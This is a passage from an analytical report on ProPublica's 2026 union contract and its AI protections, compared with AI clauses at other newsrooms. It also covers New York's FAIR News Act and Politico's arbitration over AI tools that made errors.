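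Readership can fall for reasons other than AI. Chartbeat pointed out that 2024 had unusually many elections, which made 2025 look worse by comparison. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported that direct visits and links within sites were making up for some of the lost search traffic.

Business Insider's latest layoffs involve nearly all these complications. It announced its third round of the year on December 2, 2026 (Katz, 2026, *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*). *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was cutting about a quarter of its staff and that AI answers were eroding its search traffic. In the first memo to employees that day, published in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026), chief executive Christian Baesler wrote only that the company had a new plan and was "becoming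 a smaller company."

Business Insider had lost traffic to AI, started using AI to write some of its stories, and got a new chief executive within six months. There is no good way to tell how many of the layoffs each of these caused. A clause that banned replacing staff with AI might not cover the layoffs if the company showed that it cut the jobs because of lost traffic.

### How strong was the case for protection in advance?

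ProPublica was less exposed than these companies to a fall in search traffic because it sells little advertising. It could still suffer indirectly, since people who never see its stories are less likely to become donors. Sudden cuts were unlikely because it had reserves, a specialty that AI could not take over and a record of avoiding layoffs.

There was perhaps a 10 to 30 percent chance that ProPublica would lay off at least one union member mainly because of AI over a three-year contract. That is a guess, because no one has the data to calculate it. The risk was higher for copy editors and audience staff than for investigative reporters, and it grew during the talks as AI improved. Mahadevan told Bauder that newsrooms would look completely different and that "people will lose jobs," though he also expected new ones.

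ProPublica was more likely to leave jobs unfilled than to lay anyone off, so a promise not to replace jobs with AI would have covered more of the risk than a ban on layoffs alone.

The union also had good reason to ask early. Before management has chosen any jobs to cut, a promise limits its flexibility but doesn't require it to give up any particular saving. Once management has bought the software and budgeted for the savings, the union has to get it to give them up.

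The evidence from other newsrooms supports general layoff protection more strongly than a ban on AI replacement alone. Employers in 2026 cut jobs because subscribers weren't interested, customers had changed or people in another country could do the work. A seniority rule, severance pay or recall rights could help an employee in any of those situations, without the union having to prove that AI was responsible.

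## What did the July 2026 contract give the union?

The four-year contract that ProPublica's staff ratified on July 31, 2026, gives them raises of 13 to 24 percent, just-cause protection and recall rights if they are laid off. It also requires an AI policy and provides for a committee on AI. The union's summary does not mention a seniority rule for layoffs, severance pay or a ban on replacing people with AI.

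Almost everything known about the terms comes from that summary, which The NewsGuild published as a list of highlights. CWA repeated parts in its newsletter. Neither side seems to have published the contract itself, and ProPublica doesn't appear to have commented on the deal. The union said members voted "overwhelmingly" in favor but gave no count, although it had reported exact percentages for the strike vote in March.

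### From the strike to the vote

On the picket line, DeCarava told The Objective that the union was "not going away until we get this contract." Poynter (2026) reported that the Guild announced no further strike dates that day but did not rule out more strikes. At the end of April, the Guild still had four of its five authorized strike days left.

The union apparently never carried out its threat of a second walkout. The NewsGuild's account of the campaign mentions a single 24-hour strike, and the local's news page, the NewsGuild of New York's *Front Page News* (2026), has no ProPublica item from early June until the ratification. Nobody seems to have reported a date for a second walkout, so the threat probably remained general.

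Little is public about the bargaining between the April strike and the July contract. On April 30, three weeks after the strike, CJR quoted Evans as saying that management did not see the contract as "a useful vehicle to make any explicit guarantees" about AI. Three months later, ProPublica agreed to a contract with AI commitments. Management must have changed its position, but neither side has explained when, or what the union gave up in return.

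### Pay, office days and health insurance

A 13 percent raise over four years is about 3.1 percent a year, compounded, and a 24 percent raise is about 5.5 percent. Whether the raises keep up with the cost of living depends on inflation through mid-2030. If prices rise 2 percent a year, the Federal Reserve's target, an employee with the smallest raise will be about 4 percent better off after inflation. If prices rise 4 percent a year, the same employee will be about 3 percent worse off. An employee with the largest raise would gain in both cases.

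The union did not report how many people get the larger raises, or whether any of the money compensates staff for their three years without a contract. If part of the 13 percent is catch-up pay, the smallest raises are less generous than they look.

The contract also sets minimum salaries, starting at $75,000, compared with $68,500 in the Forbes contract. About 15 percent of the unit, or some 23 people, will also get individual raises. They include local reporters and business-side employees, the two groups whose low pay the union complained about during the strike.

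Management can require at most two days a week in the office until September 2029, when it can raise the limit to three for roughly the last year of the contract. The union said the deal also locks in health insurance that saves members with dependents thousands of dollars a year.

### Just cause and recall

The union's clearest win was just cause protection, which guarantees due process and union representation to anyone facing discipline or dismissal. In March, the NewsGuild of New York had listed it first among the protections it said management was refusing.

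This also gives staff some protection in disputes over AI. ProPublica's code of ethics includes principles for using AI. If ProPublica fired a reporter for breaking one of them, the union could ask an arbitrator to decide whether the mistake justified dismissal. An arbitrator might find that a warning would have been enough for a reporter who failed to check one AI-generated figure.

Olalde had asked for the right to refuse AI tools, however, and just cause is a poor substitute. A reporter who refused to use a transcription tool could still face discipline, though the union could argue that the penalty was too harsh, especially if the tool had a record of errors.

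The union called the 14-month recall list one of the longest in the industry. It covers anyone laid off, whatever the reason.

### What the AI terms require

The contract requires ProPublica to maintain an AI policy that commits it to transparency about its use of AI and to "human involvement in the implementation of any AI tools." ProPublica had already published principles on disclosure and human review in March. The main change is that it can't abolish the policy while the contract lasts.

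How much more the union can enforce depends on wording that isn't public. Suppose ProPublica used AI to write summaries of its stories and didn't tell readers. If the promise of transparency is in the contract itself, the union could file a grievance. But if the contract only requires ProPublica to have a policy, management could answer that it has one and that following it is an editorial matter.

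The phrase about human involvement is ambiguous too. It could mean that a person must check what an AI tool produces, which the union had wanted and ProPublica had already promised. Or it could mean only that people take part in deciding how to introduce the tool.

State law may soon require some of the same transparency about AI. In early June, New York's legislature passed the NY FAIR News Act and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. According to the NewsGuild of New York, which campaigned for it, the bill requires news organizations to put clear disclaimers on content "substantially or wholly" generated by AI. The bill would rarely affect ProPublica's stories, because its journalists write them themselves. A contract promise of transparency could go further than the bill if it covered uses such as document analysis.

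The other AI term creates a committee on which union members "will have a say in issues related to technology." Philip had told CJR that the staff wanted a seat at the table, and the committee gives them one. It could be quite useful if management shares its plans early. For example, a copy editor who learns that ProPublica is testing an editing tool can point out the tool's errors before ProPublica signs a contract with the vendor.

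But "a say" could mean anything from advice to a vote. The union hasn't reported how often the committee meets, who chairs it, or whether ProPublica must wait for its opinion before adopting a tool. The committee probably can't block management's decisions, since the union would likely have publicized that power.

### Which demands did the union win?

The ProPublica summary is an incomplete guide to the contract. It has about ten bullet points and omits arbitration, which the contract almost certainly provides for because just cause would be hard to enforce without it. By comparison, the Pacific Northwest Staff Union and Writers Guild of America West's *PNWSU WGSU Proposed CBA Settlement* (2026), a draft contract for employees of the Hollywood writers' union, has 32 articles, including separate ones on seniority, layoff and recall, just cause, arbitration and generative AI.

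So the contract could contain a clause that the summary omits, though this is more likely for some clauses than others. The NewsGuild would very likely have announced a ban on AI layoffs at ProPublica, because a ban had been a central demand of the strike and the NewsGuild promotes such bans at other outlets, for instance in *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The union would probably have listed a full seniority rule too, but it might have left out a weak one, such as a rule that used seniority only to break ties.

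The silence on severance is harder to interpret. Before the strike, management had offered extra severance for AI layoffs and a promise not to make digital replicas. Both terms could be in the contract, since the union had little reason to publicize terms it had considered inadequate. The union could also have traded them for something else.

In the table, "not listed" means the union did not mention the item in its summary. The information about management's earlier positions comes partly from the union.

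| Demand | Management's position before the strike | Term the union reported in July | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layoffs or replacement because of AI | Refused, but offered extra severance | None | Not listed |
| A say over new AI tools | Refused to bargain over issues as they arose | AI committee with union members | Partly won |
| Right to refuse an AI tool | Refused | None | Not listed |
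| Disclosure and human involvement | Promised in its own policy only | Required AI policy with commitments to both | Partly won |
| Just cause | Disputed: management said it had made an offer, the union said it had refused | Due process and representation | Won |
| Seniority in layoffs | Refused | None, but a 14-month recall list | Not listed |
| Raises that keep up with living costs | Amount not public | 13 to 24 percent over four years | Partly won |
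| Smaller pay gaps | Not public | Individual raises for about 15 percent of the unit | Partly won |
| No monitoring of staff's AI use | Not public | None | Not listed |
| Consent and pay for AI training deals | Not public | None | Not listed |

On AI, management seems to have conceded the most where it had already voluntarily made a similar promise. As far as outsiders can tell, it kept control over which tools to buy and how many people to employ.

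### A hypothetical layoff

ProPublica was still hiring in November, when it announced five new journalists for its California newsroom (ProPublica, 2026). But the contract runs until 2030, and its layoff terms will matter only if ProPublica lays off staff.

Suppose that in March 2028 ProPublica loses a grant worth $2 million a year. It buys an AI editing tool for $40,000 a year and lays off two of its five copy editors, who each cost $120,000 a year in salary and benefits. This saves $200,000 a year, a tenth of the lost grant, so ProPublica makes other cuts too. The three remaining editors check the tool's work.

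Copy editors are a realistic choice for this example. Management at The Seattle Times agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but the union complained that this left copy editors and photographers unprotected, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026).

Under the ban on AI layoffs that the union demanded, the Guild would file a grievance, and the two sides would argue about why ProPublica cut the jobs. Management would blame the loss of the grant and say it would have laid off nobody if the money had kept coming. The union would blame the AI tool, arguing that without it three people could not have edited everything, and ProPublica would have had to save the money elsewhere.

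The union and management would both be right, because the layoffs had two causes and neither would have been enough alone. The result would depend on how the contract defined an AI layoff. The union should win if the arbitrator had to ask whether ProPublica would have cut these two jobs without the tool, but management would have the better case if the clause covered only layoffs caused "primarily" or "directly" by AI.

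The facts might also be in dispute. In a real case, the arbitrator wouldn't know for certain that three editors needed the tool to keep up, but could compare cuts across departments. If departments with no new software also lost two-fifths of their staff, the budget would look like the real reason for the cuts to the copy desk. If they lost only a twentieth, those cuts would be hard to explain without the tool. The arbitrator would also want to know whether ProPublica began testing the tool before or after it learned about the grant.

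Management would hold most of this evidence. Employers generally have to give a union the records it needs to pursue a grievance, but the crucial judgment, for example that the copy desk needs fewer people, may never have been written down.

The burden of proof makes this worse for the union. Arbitrators normally require an employer to prove just cause when it fires someone for misconduct, but in most other grievances the union has to prove that the employer broke the contract. A union that wanted a workable ban could bargain for a presumption that any layoff within a year of management adopting a tool that does the same work is an AI layoff, unless management shows otherwise.

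If the Guild won, the arbitrator could order ProPublica to rehire both editors with back pay. ProPublica would still be short of money, though, and could cut two other jobs that software had not affected. CalMatters' contract bars the company from replacing any employee's position with AI, but layoffs still followed, according to the NewsGuild's *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs*. The laid-off staff were at least entitled to ten weeks' severance.

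The seniority rule the union demanded would have protected the longest-serving of the five copy editors, whatever the reason for the cuts. The Texas Tribune, another nonprofit newsroom, had its first layoffs in 2023. It laid off 10 percent of its staff, including some of its longest-serving employees, according to the NewsGuild.

**Under management's severance offer**, both editors would lose their jobs, and the offer would affect only how much ProPublica paid them. The amounts management offered are not public. If ordinary severance were ten weeks' pay and an AI layoff doubled it, an editor earning $90,000 a year would get about $17,000 more, and two editors at that salary would together get about $35,000 more.

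The union would have the same trouble proving the cause, but ProPublica would have much less reason to fight the claim. It might pay the $35,000 to avoid arbitration, since about two months of savings would cover it. The clause would be easier to enforce than a ban, mainly because it would protect the jobs less.

Under the contract as summarized, ProPublica could probably make both layoffs. It would have an AI policy, and three humans would be checking the tool's work. The AI committee might have discussed the tool beforehand and objected to it, but nothing the union has reported would let the committee stop the purchase or the layoffs.

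Just cause doesn't cover job cuts, so it would not normally help either editor, but it could matter if the layoff were a disguised firing. If one of the two had led the union's criticism of the tool, and ProPublica advertised for a new copy editor a month later, the union could argue that management had used the lost grant as an excuse. It could also complain to the labor board about retaliation.

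Recall would give both laid-off editors priority for openings until May 2029. If one of the three remaining copy editors retired in January 2029 and ProPublica decided to fill the job, a laid-off editor would be among the first considered. But ProPublica could leave the job empty and use the tool for more of the work. It might also create a new job, such as "AI editing lead," and argue that the laid-off editors weren't qualified for it. Some contracts at other outlets address this by requiring transfers to other roles with appropriate training.

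The jobs that do open may not suit the people waiting for them. For example, ProPublica could hire five reporters in California, as it did in November, while two copy editors in New York waited for a job they could do.

The Guild could also ask to bargain over the effects of the layoff, unless it had given up that right in the contract. Unions can't stop layoffs but can negotiate to soften them, according to *How newsroom unions intervene when members get laid off*, from Rutgers' School of Management and Labor Relations. Federal law would add little. Congress designed the WARN Act of 1988 for mass factory closures, as Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) notes, and it generally requires advance notice only when at least 50 people lose their jobs.

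In this example, the contract is worth much less to the two editors than a ban the union could enforce. The difference is smaller if the ban includes a word like "directly", because the union might well lose the arbitration. The recall list would apply either way.

### Did the strike produce the deal?

The two sides reached a deal within 114 days of the strike, after 28 months of talks had failed to produce one. This timing is only weak evidence that the strike worked. Suppose the chance of a deal in those 114 days was one in four without an effective strike and one in two with an effective one. A deal would then only double the odds that the strike had worked. Long negotiations also tend to end eventually, and the sides may have been close on many subjects by April.

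The time between the strike and the July contract is weak evidence of whether the strike influenced management. Even if management had given in the next morning, the two sides would still have needed weeks to agree on wording for a full contract. Management might also have ignored the strike and settled in July because both sides were tired.

Comparing management's offers before and after the strike would be more informative, but few of the earlier ones are public. Management said it had already proposed a standard form of just cause. If so, the strike may have improved the wording or achieved nothing on this point. Nobody has published the raises ProPublica was offering in April, so the minimum of 13 percent could be a small gain over an offer of, say, 12 percent or a large one over an offer of 6.

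The AI terms are the best evidence that management changed its position. Before the strike, and for at least three weeks after it, management opposed explicit guarantees on AI in the contract. By July it had accepted a required policy and a committee. The strike may have contributed to that change, as may the four remaining strike days, the pending labor board charge, and the petition and letters that brought in thousands of supporters. The legislature's June vote on AI disclaimers may also have made promising transparency seem like a smaller concession.

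The union probably made concessions too. According to Reuters Institute, the strike followed talks that failed to produce a contract with a ban on AI-related layoffs. If the Guild dropped its demand for the ban between April and July, as the summary suggests, that could have helped produce a deal as much as anything management did.

Even a small improvement in the pay offer would have repaid strikers' lost wages within months. A day's pay on a $75,000 salary is about $290, and one extra percentage point on that employee's raise is worth $750 a year.

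The strike probably helped the union get an AI committee and a required policy, and may have sped up the deal. There is no sign that the strike won the job guarantee. Both sides' proposals from the first week of April would answer most of the remaining questions, but neither side has released them.

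## What AI protections have other journalists won?

By July 2026, dozens of American newsrooms had union contracts with AI clauses. A few of those contracts included the kind of job guarantee the ProPublica Guild had demanded, but these guarantees tend to cover only generative AI, current employees or certain kinds of work.

### How common are AI clauses?

The NewsGuild's first AI clauses date from 2023. Early in 2026, 57 of its 283 American news contracts, or 20 percent, had an AI clause. By late July the number was between 85 and 90, Schleuss told Axios, so the union had added about 30 in five months.

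If all of those contracts are at news organizations, about 30 percent now have an AI clause. But NewsGuild-CWA says it also represents staff at 97 nonprofits and 75 labor unions. The later figure may include some of them.

The count also leaves out some protections. The newsroom contract at The New York Times has older rules on automation and subcontracting that make layoffs difficult. In the NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, Isaac Aronow, an editor on the bargaining committee, said these rules would protect staff if the company tried to "automate us out of a job with AI." Journalists at ABC News belong to a different union, the Writers Guild of America East.

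Most American journalists have no union contract. About one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by CJR.

Union announcements often don't show how strong an AI clause is. In November, staff at the Maine Trust for Local News ratified a contract covering nearly 200 workers. Phillips (2026) mentions the contract's "AI protections" in *News Guild of Maine Ratifies Historic, Expanded Contract* without giving details, so the phrase could mean a ban on layoffs or a meeting twice a year.

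### Bans on AI layoffs

The broadest ban among the NewsGuild's examples is at The New Republic, a political magazine. Its contract lets union members use generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not as "a primary tool." Management also may not use AI to lay people off, cut their pay or fill vacant jobs. Most bans don't cover vacant jobs, though the magazine could presumably still leave a job empty to save money.

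In 2024, Ziff Davis agreed to a contract that banned layoffs and salary cuts caused by generative AI. The ban was the first of its kind in a NewsGuild contract, according to Nieman Lab (2024), and covered about 60 people at Mashable, Lifehacker and PC Mag. But the contract put no specific limits on what AI could do, and allowed it to draft whole articles as long as this happened "at the direction of and with the editorial review of human beings."

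Ziff Davis thus kept the editorial freedom that ProPublica's management feared losing. It can also still cut jobs for other reasons. In February 2026, its unionized staff voted no confidence in an executive after multiple rounds of layoffs over two years, according to the NewsGuild of New York (2026).

The ABC News ban, ratified in early 2025, covers only current employees, so a producer hired in 2026 might have no protection, depending on how the contract defines "current." CalMatters made a seemingly broader promise that AI would not replace any employee's position, but it later laid off staff.

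The Texas Tribune is the closest comparison to ProPublica. It is a nonprofit that voluntarily recognized a wall-to-wall union, and the two sides took about two years to reach a first contract, which members approved unanimously in 2026. According to the NewsGuild's *Texas Tribune Guild members secure raises, AI protections and guaranteed benefits*, management promised not to lay off journalists to replace their "news-gathering and reporting work" with AI. Employees who aren't journalists get eight extra weeks of severance if the Tribune lays them off "solely" to implement AI. The contract also includes seniority protection in layoffs.

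Both AI promises have gaps. A copy editor is a journalist but doesn't gather news or report, so neither promise clearly applies. An accountant might lose the extra severance if the Tribune bought accounting software in the same year that donations fell, because AI would not be the sole reason for the layoff. An accountant who did qualify and earned the contract's minimum salary of $62,000 would get eight weeks' pay, or about $9,500.

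Journalists at Time ratified a contract in May that their union local, the NewsGuild of New York, said has strong protections against AI job losses. The local, which also represents ProPublica's staff, said in its announcement, *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026), that the Time unit had just over 50 people.

### Notice, committees and outside standards

Other clauses regulate how management introduces AI but don't prevent job cuts. One of the earliest is at FT Specialist, a Financial Times division whose contract was ratified in August 2023. Management must talk to the union before introducing any "new technology," and the union can then immediately bargain over the effects, Nieman Lab reported. This right doesn't let the union reject the technology. Because the clause covers any new technology, the two sides don't have to argue about whether a tool counts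 as generative AI.

Employees at the Centre Daily Times, a McClatchy newspaper in Pennsylvania, get at least 30 days' notice of a major technological change, according to the NewsGuild. That is enough time to test a tool and report its errors, but one newsroom's objections may not change much if the company has already signed a contract for the tool that covers all its newspapers.

Committees usually give a union even less. Tech workers at The New York Times struck for eight days and won a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence," which must meet twice a year if the union asks. The wording requires only discussion. Aronow said colleagues covered by the agreement had told the newsroom's negotiators it did not address their concerns, because it lacked strict enforcement and did not require the union's consent.

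If Ziff Davis goes ahead with generative AI tools, its contract requires it to form a subcommittee that includes union members to discuss its plans. This makes union members more likely to hear about a tool before they have to use it.

MinnPost, a nonprofit newsroom in Minnesota, has a contract that requires it to follow the AI guidelines of the Associated Press and the Society of Professional Journalists. The contract, which took effect in January 2024, also requires a human to edit and fact-check anything AI generates. Management can't weaken the guidelines by itself, as it could with its own policy, but outside experts can update them as the technology changes. A similar clause could have settled the dispute between ProPublica and its union over human review and disclosure, but not the one over jobs, which journalism ethics codes generally don't cover.

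### Bylines, likenesses and who does the work

Journalists have had more success controlling the use of their names. At the Centre Daily Times, they can withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty. In April 2026 the newspaper had no union, and McClatchy was publishing AI-repackaged stories there under the original reporter's name. Several employees began talking about a union after the AI tool arrived, and they had a contract within the year.

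Without a clause like this, reporters may have little say over whether their names appear on AI-generated content. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, indicated that the company would use reporters' names on such content wherever a union contract did not forbid it, CJR reported. At the Idaho Statesman, another McClatchy paper, reporters worried that refusing a byline would lower their page views, which their managers track. So a clause that allows refusal "without penalty" may need to cover evaluations as well as discipline.

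Management can readily accept a byline clause because it can usually still publish the story. The clause protects reporters' reputations and may embarrass a company into changing its tools. Journalists at two Ohio newspapers tried this in October, announcing that they would withhold their bylines for 14 days from stories featuring a new chatbot, according to the NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026).

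Employers also seem fairly willing to promise not to imitate their staff. Ziff Davis agreed not to use generative AI to impersonate an employee without consent. That same month, the new owners of a defunct technology blog began publishing AI-generated articles under its former writers' names.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's contract, which members ratified 156 to 4 in the fall of 2026, combines several of these protections. According to Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*, the newspaper may not mimic employees without their consent or use realistic AI-generated images or videos for editorial purposes. Employees can also remove their bylines from AI-generated content.

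Another of its terms may do more to protect jobs. It gives Guild members a part in building and running the newspaper's AI tools, and requires their involvement in making or checking AI-generated content. If the Inquirer automated its event listings, for example, a union member would have to create or check them, not a manager or an outside company. The requirement doesn't guarantee any particular number of jobs, since one person might check what five people used to write. But it keeps some of the new work in the union, and it will still apply if AI takes over tasks nobody anticipated during the negotiations.

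### A share of AI licensing income

Publishers sell their archives to AI companies, and journalists at The New York Times want part of the money. Under their current contract, writers get a percentage when the company licenses an article to a publication in, say, Brazil, but Aronow said they get nothing when it licenses the whole archive for AI training.

Management struck out the proposal. Marc Lacey, a managing editor, replied that licensing income helps pay for the newsroom and that Times journalists are already among the best paid in the industry. The union's argument from consistency is stronger than its argument from need. If writers deserve a share when one article is sold abroad, it is hard to see why they deserve none when a company buys all of them. Dividing the money would be difficult because nobody can easily measure how much one article contributed to an AI model, so an equal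 share for each employee would be simpler.

Journalists' shares of AI licensing revenue might be modest. If a publisher earned $20 million a year from AI licensing and gave a tenth of it to 1,500 journalists, each would get about $1,300. That would be a welcome bonus but would not make up for losing a job. None of the NewsGuild's published examples of strong AI clauses includes such a share.

### Negotiations in late 2026

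The Times talks have been slow. According to Aronow, the union presented its AI proposal at the first bargaining session, and management returned it at the second with everything crossed out and replaced by the tech workers' committee language. The newsroom already had an AI committee, which Aronow co-chaired.

New York Times management offered protection against digital replicas and addressed concerns about AI in performance reviews. But on April 27 it rejected or altered most of the union's other proposals, including a requirement for human oversight. *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* (Katz, 2026) reports that union members protested outside the event in September over health care and AI. The union has since announced that management will pay a $2 million health care bill, but neither side seems to have announced an agreement on AI.

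The Seattle Times has offered more, promising that AI will not interview sources or write stories, the core of a reporter's job. But when the union picketed at lunchtime on September 30, it was asking for a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job, Kaste reported. Management's offer covers only certain tasks, so it gives reporters a lot of protection but photographers and copy editors almost none.

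Some unions in smaller newsrooms are still seeking more basic rules. Lee Enterprises, which owns The Daily News in Longview, Washington, would not commit to avoiding deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), according to the union's account in The Daily Chronicle's *Longview NewsGuild*.

The threat of a strike seems to have helped at Reuters. In November, 94 percent of those voting authorized one, and the union complained that management had rejected AI protections. On December 7, about three weeks after the union announced the vote, the two sides reached a tentative three-year deal with a 12 percent raise and "new guardrails on AI" (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract*). The unit's nearly 300 members were due to vote the next day (Roush, 2026, *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal*). Neither report describes the guardrails.

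### How does ProPublica's contract compare?

The table leaves out contracts whose AI terms the union has described only in general language. "None reported" means accounts of the deal do not mention a strike.

| Employer | Main AI terms | Strike before the deal |
|---|---|---|
| The New Republic | No AI layoffs, pay cuts or filling of vacancies | None reported |
| Ziff Davis (2024) | No layoffs or salary cuts caused by generative AI | Authorized but averted |
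| ABC News (2025) | No generative-AI layoffs of current employees; notice and bargaining | None reported |
| CalMatters (2025) | No replacement of any employee's position | None reported |
| Texas Tribune (2026) | No AI layoffs to replace reporting work; extra severance for non-journalists | None reported |
| MinnPost (2024) | Outside guidelines and human review | None reported |
| New York Times tech workers | Discussion committee | Eight days |
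| ProPublica (2026) | Required AI policy and a committee | 24 hours |

Judging by the union's summary, ProPublica's AI terms are among the weaker ones here. They are probably stronger than the tech workers' committee alone, because ProPublica must also keep a policy that commits it to transparency and human involvement. But they are much weaker than the terms that the Texas Tribune and CalMatters, both much smaller nonprofits, agreed to.

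ProPublica's staff did better on pay, with minimum raises averaging about 3.1 percent a year. Most Texas Tribune employees get 3 percent in 2026 and at least 1 percent in each of the next two years, a guaranteed average of about 1.7 percent a year. They also get a 2 percent raise for every three years they stay. Time's raises of 8.75 to 11 percent over three years average between 2.8 and 3.5 percent a year.

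This may reflect a trade between pay and AI protections. ProPublica had plenty of money and wanted to keep control of staffing, so it may have found raises easier to give. The Texas Tribune had laid off staff in 2023, when it and the rest of the industry were short of money, so it may have found it easier to make a promise about AI, which costs nothing in the first year. But ProPublica could probably have afforded larger raises anyway, and three contracts are too few to establish a pattern.

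The two groups that went on strike got committees, while others got job guarantees without striking. This is probably because unions strike against the employers who resist most. An employer willing to ban AI layoffs will usually agree to it before a strike, so the table isn't evidence that striking is counterproductive.

A credible threat to strike can be enough to win a deal. At New York magazine, 97 percent of unionized journalists threatened to strike in early 2025, partly over replacement by AI, and won a contract with AI protections without walking out. Staff at Ziff Davis voted to walk out during Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, when their sites earn commissions from roughly 100 shopping articles. The company settled the day before the sale began. ProPublica's staff had no comparable event around which to time a strike.

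### What did the printers have that journalists lack?

New York's newspaper printers won a much stronger guarantee in 1974. Their union agreed to let The New York Times and the Daily News automate typesetting in return for lifetime job guarantees for the printers working there.

The printers had a lot to bargain with. They set the type for every page, and their contracts limited what the publishers could automate. Their strike in 1962 and 1963 had also shut down most of the city's major newspapers for 114 days. The publishers knew that computers would save them a great deal of labor, so there was a large and fairly predictable gain to share.

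Journalists at ProPublica were in a weaker position. Management did not need their permission to buy AI software, and readers could still visit the website during the strike. There were also no obvious savings to share with staff, since management said AI layoffs were unlikely. The union did not yet have a first contract, so it had no rule on automation that it could offer to relax.

Some journalists have a little of the bargaining power the printers had. The Times Guild could trade its automation and subcontracting rules for money or guarantees, and the Inquirer's staff could trade their right to be involved in AI tools. Journalists in general also have some bargaining power because they can judge whether an AI tool's work is good enough to publish, and management may need their cooperation to improve it. That power will shrink if the tools come to need less correction.

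Even the printers' agreement protected only existing printers. The newspapers did not have to replace those who retired or died, and the job of newspaper typesetter eventually disappeared. ABC's guarantee for current employees could have the same result, although it lasts only as long as the contract.

### New York's FAIR News Act

A law could cover newsrooms where journalists have no union. New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, by 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly (Post-Journal, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, 2026). The Hollywood actors' and writers' unions supported it (Manfredi, *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, 2026).

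The bill would require a conspicuous label at the top of any article, image or video that generative AI had "substantially" created, and a spoken announcement at the start of audio. The state attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for later ones, or ask a court to stop publication. These details come from *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion article opposing the bill from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

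The bill declares that the state has "a strong interest in the preservation of human news work," but this is a statement of purpose, and none of the requirements that R Street describes would stop an employer from replacing workers. Labels might indirectly discourage employers from doing so if publishers feared losing readers' trust. The union's contracts can protect jobs directly, so the bill would add little job protection for union members.

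Publishers and broadcasters argue that the bill violates the First Amendment, since the Supreme Court has long held that the government may not interfere in editing. R Street also objects that the bill never defines "substantially." The bill exempts anything eligible for copyright, which depends on how much a human contributed. At Fortune, for example, Lichtenberg might have to label an AI-drafted article only if he edited it lightly, and his editors might need a lawyer to decide whether he had to.

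The vagueness is a serious flaw. If each unlabeled article counted as a separate offense, a small site that guessed wrong 20 times could owe $96,000. R Street predicts that newsrooms would label everything or stop using AI. Labeling everything would make the labels nearly useless to readers. But the bill is less burdensome than its critics suggest, because the copyright exemption would normally cover an article that a journalist reported and largely wrote. A clear definition would fix much of the vagueness, but not the constitutional problem.

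The FAIR News Act was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision on October 1, and no signature or veto seems to have been reported by early December. In November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers, calling it "inflexible" and raising free-speech concerns (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). That bill had also passed almost unanimously, so the FAIR News Act's large margins don't make a signature likely.

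Hochul vetoed 21 of the 61 bills in that batch, about a third (Clark 2026, *Full list*). The FAIR News Act probably faces a higher risk of veto than that, because it raises similar free-speech objections and applies to the press, which courts protect especially strongly. However, it is narrower than the bill she vetoed, and she could ask legislators to amend it.

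## Do AI clauses hold once they are signed?

AI clauses can hold, but enforcing them is slow. Journalists at Politico used theirs to get two AI products shut down, 21 months after their first complaint. Five unions at McClatchy newspapers filed grievances over a rewriting tool in 2026, and no rulings seem to have been reported by early December.

### The Politico arbitration

The PEN Guild's first contract, ratified in 2024, gave the union the 60 days' notice and the right to bargain described earlier. The contract also required any use of AI to follow Politico's "standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight," as Tani reported in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (2025).

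The first product, Live Summaries, ran on Politico's homepage during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice presidential debate that fall. AI wrote running summaries of the events, and no editor checked them before they appeared. According to NewsGuild-CWA's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants," which Politico's stylebook bars, and credited politicians with things others had done. The union said Politico later removed these errors without following its usual correction procedure.

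In March 2025, Politico launched Report-Builder, a tool it had developed with Capitol AI. Subscribers to Politico Pro, its expensive policy service, could ask a question and get a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to journalists' articles. An early report treated the overturning of Roe v. Wade as something that might still happen, although Politico had broken the news of the decision in 2022. Staff also made up two groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, and asked the tool what they were lobbying Congress about. It answered that the weavers were worried about data privacy and the plumbers wanted a tax deduction for tips.

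Management told Tani that a customizable summary of Politico's content was the feature subscribers requested most, and that the tool was still in beta testing. Management had earlier compared Report-Builder to a search engine and said the tool did not replace journalists. Politico's product team had fixed some of the errors, including the one about Roe.

In the arbitration, Politico's management relied on a narrower argument, that the contract didn't cover these products. Workers interviewed in *AI in Court* (Reiber, 2025) said Politico had called the summaries "just transcripts," which could not affect reporters' jobs because reporters don't transcribe. Politico also argued that the journalists' contract didn't cover tools built by its technology and business departments. At the July 11, 2025, hearing, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom,"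 according to a Nieman Lab report quoted in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025). Schatz admitted that he would not publish some of its output as articles because it did "not reflect reality."

The argument about departments had some logic, since a newsroom union doesn't normally get to bargain over a company's billing software, and Report-Builder did not change what any reporter had to do that day. But Politico used it to sell policy analysis under its own name, based on the journalists' articles, and the summaries covered live political events, as political reporters do. If the contract's coverage depended on which department built a tool, Politico could have avoided the AI clause by giving every project to its engineers.

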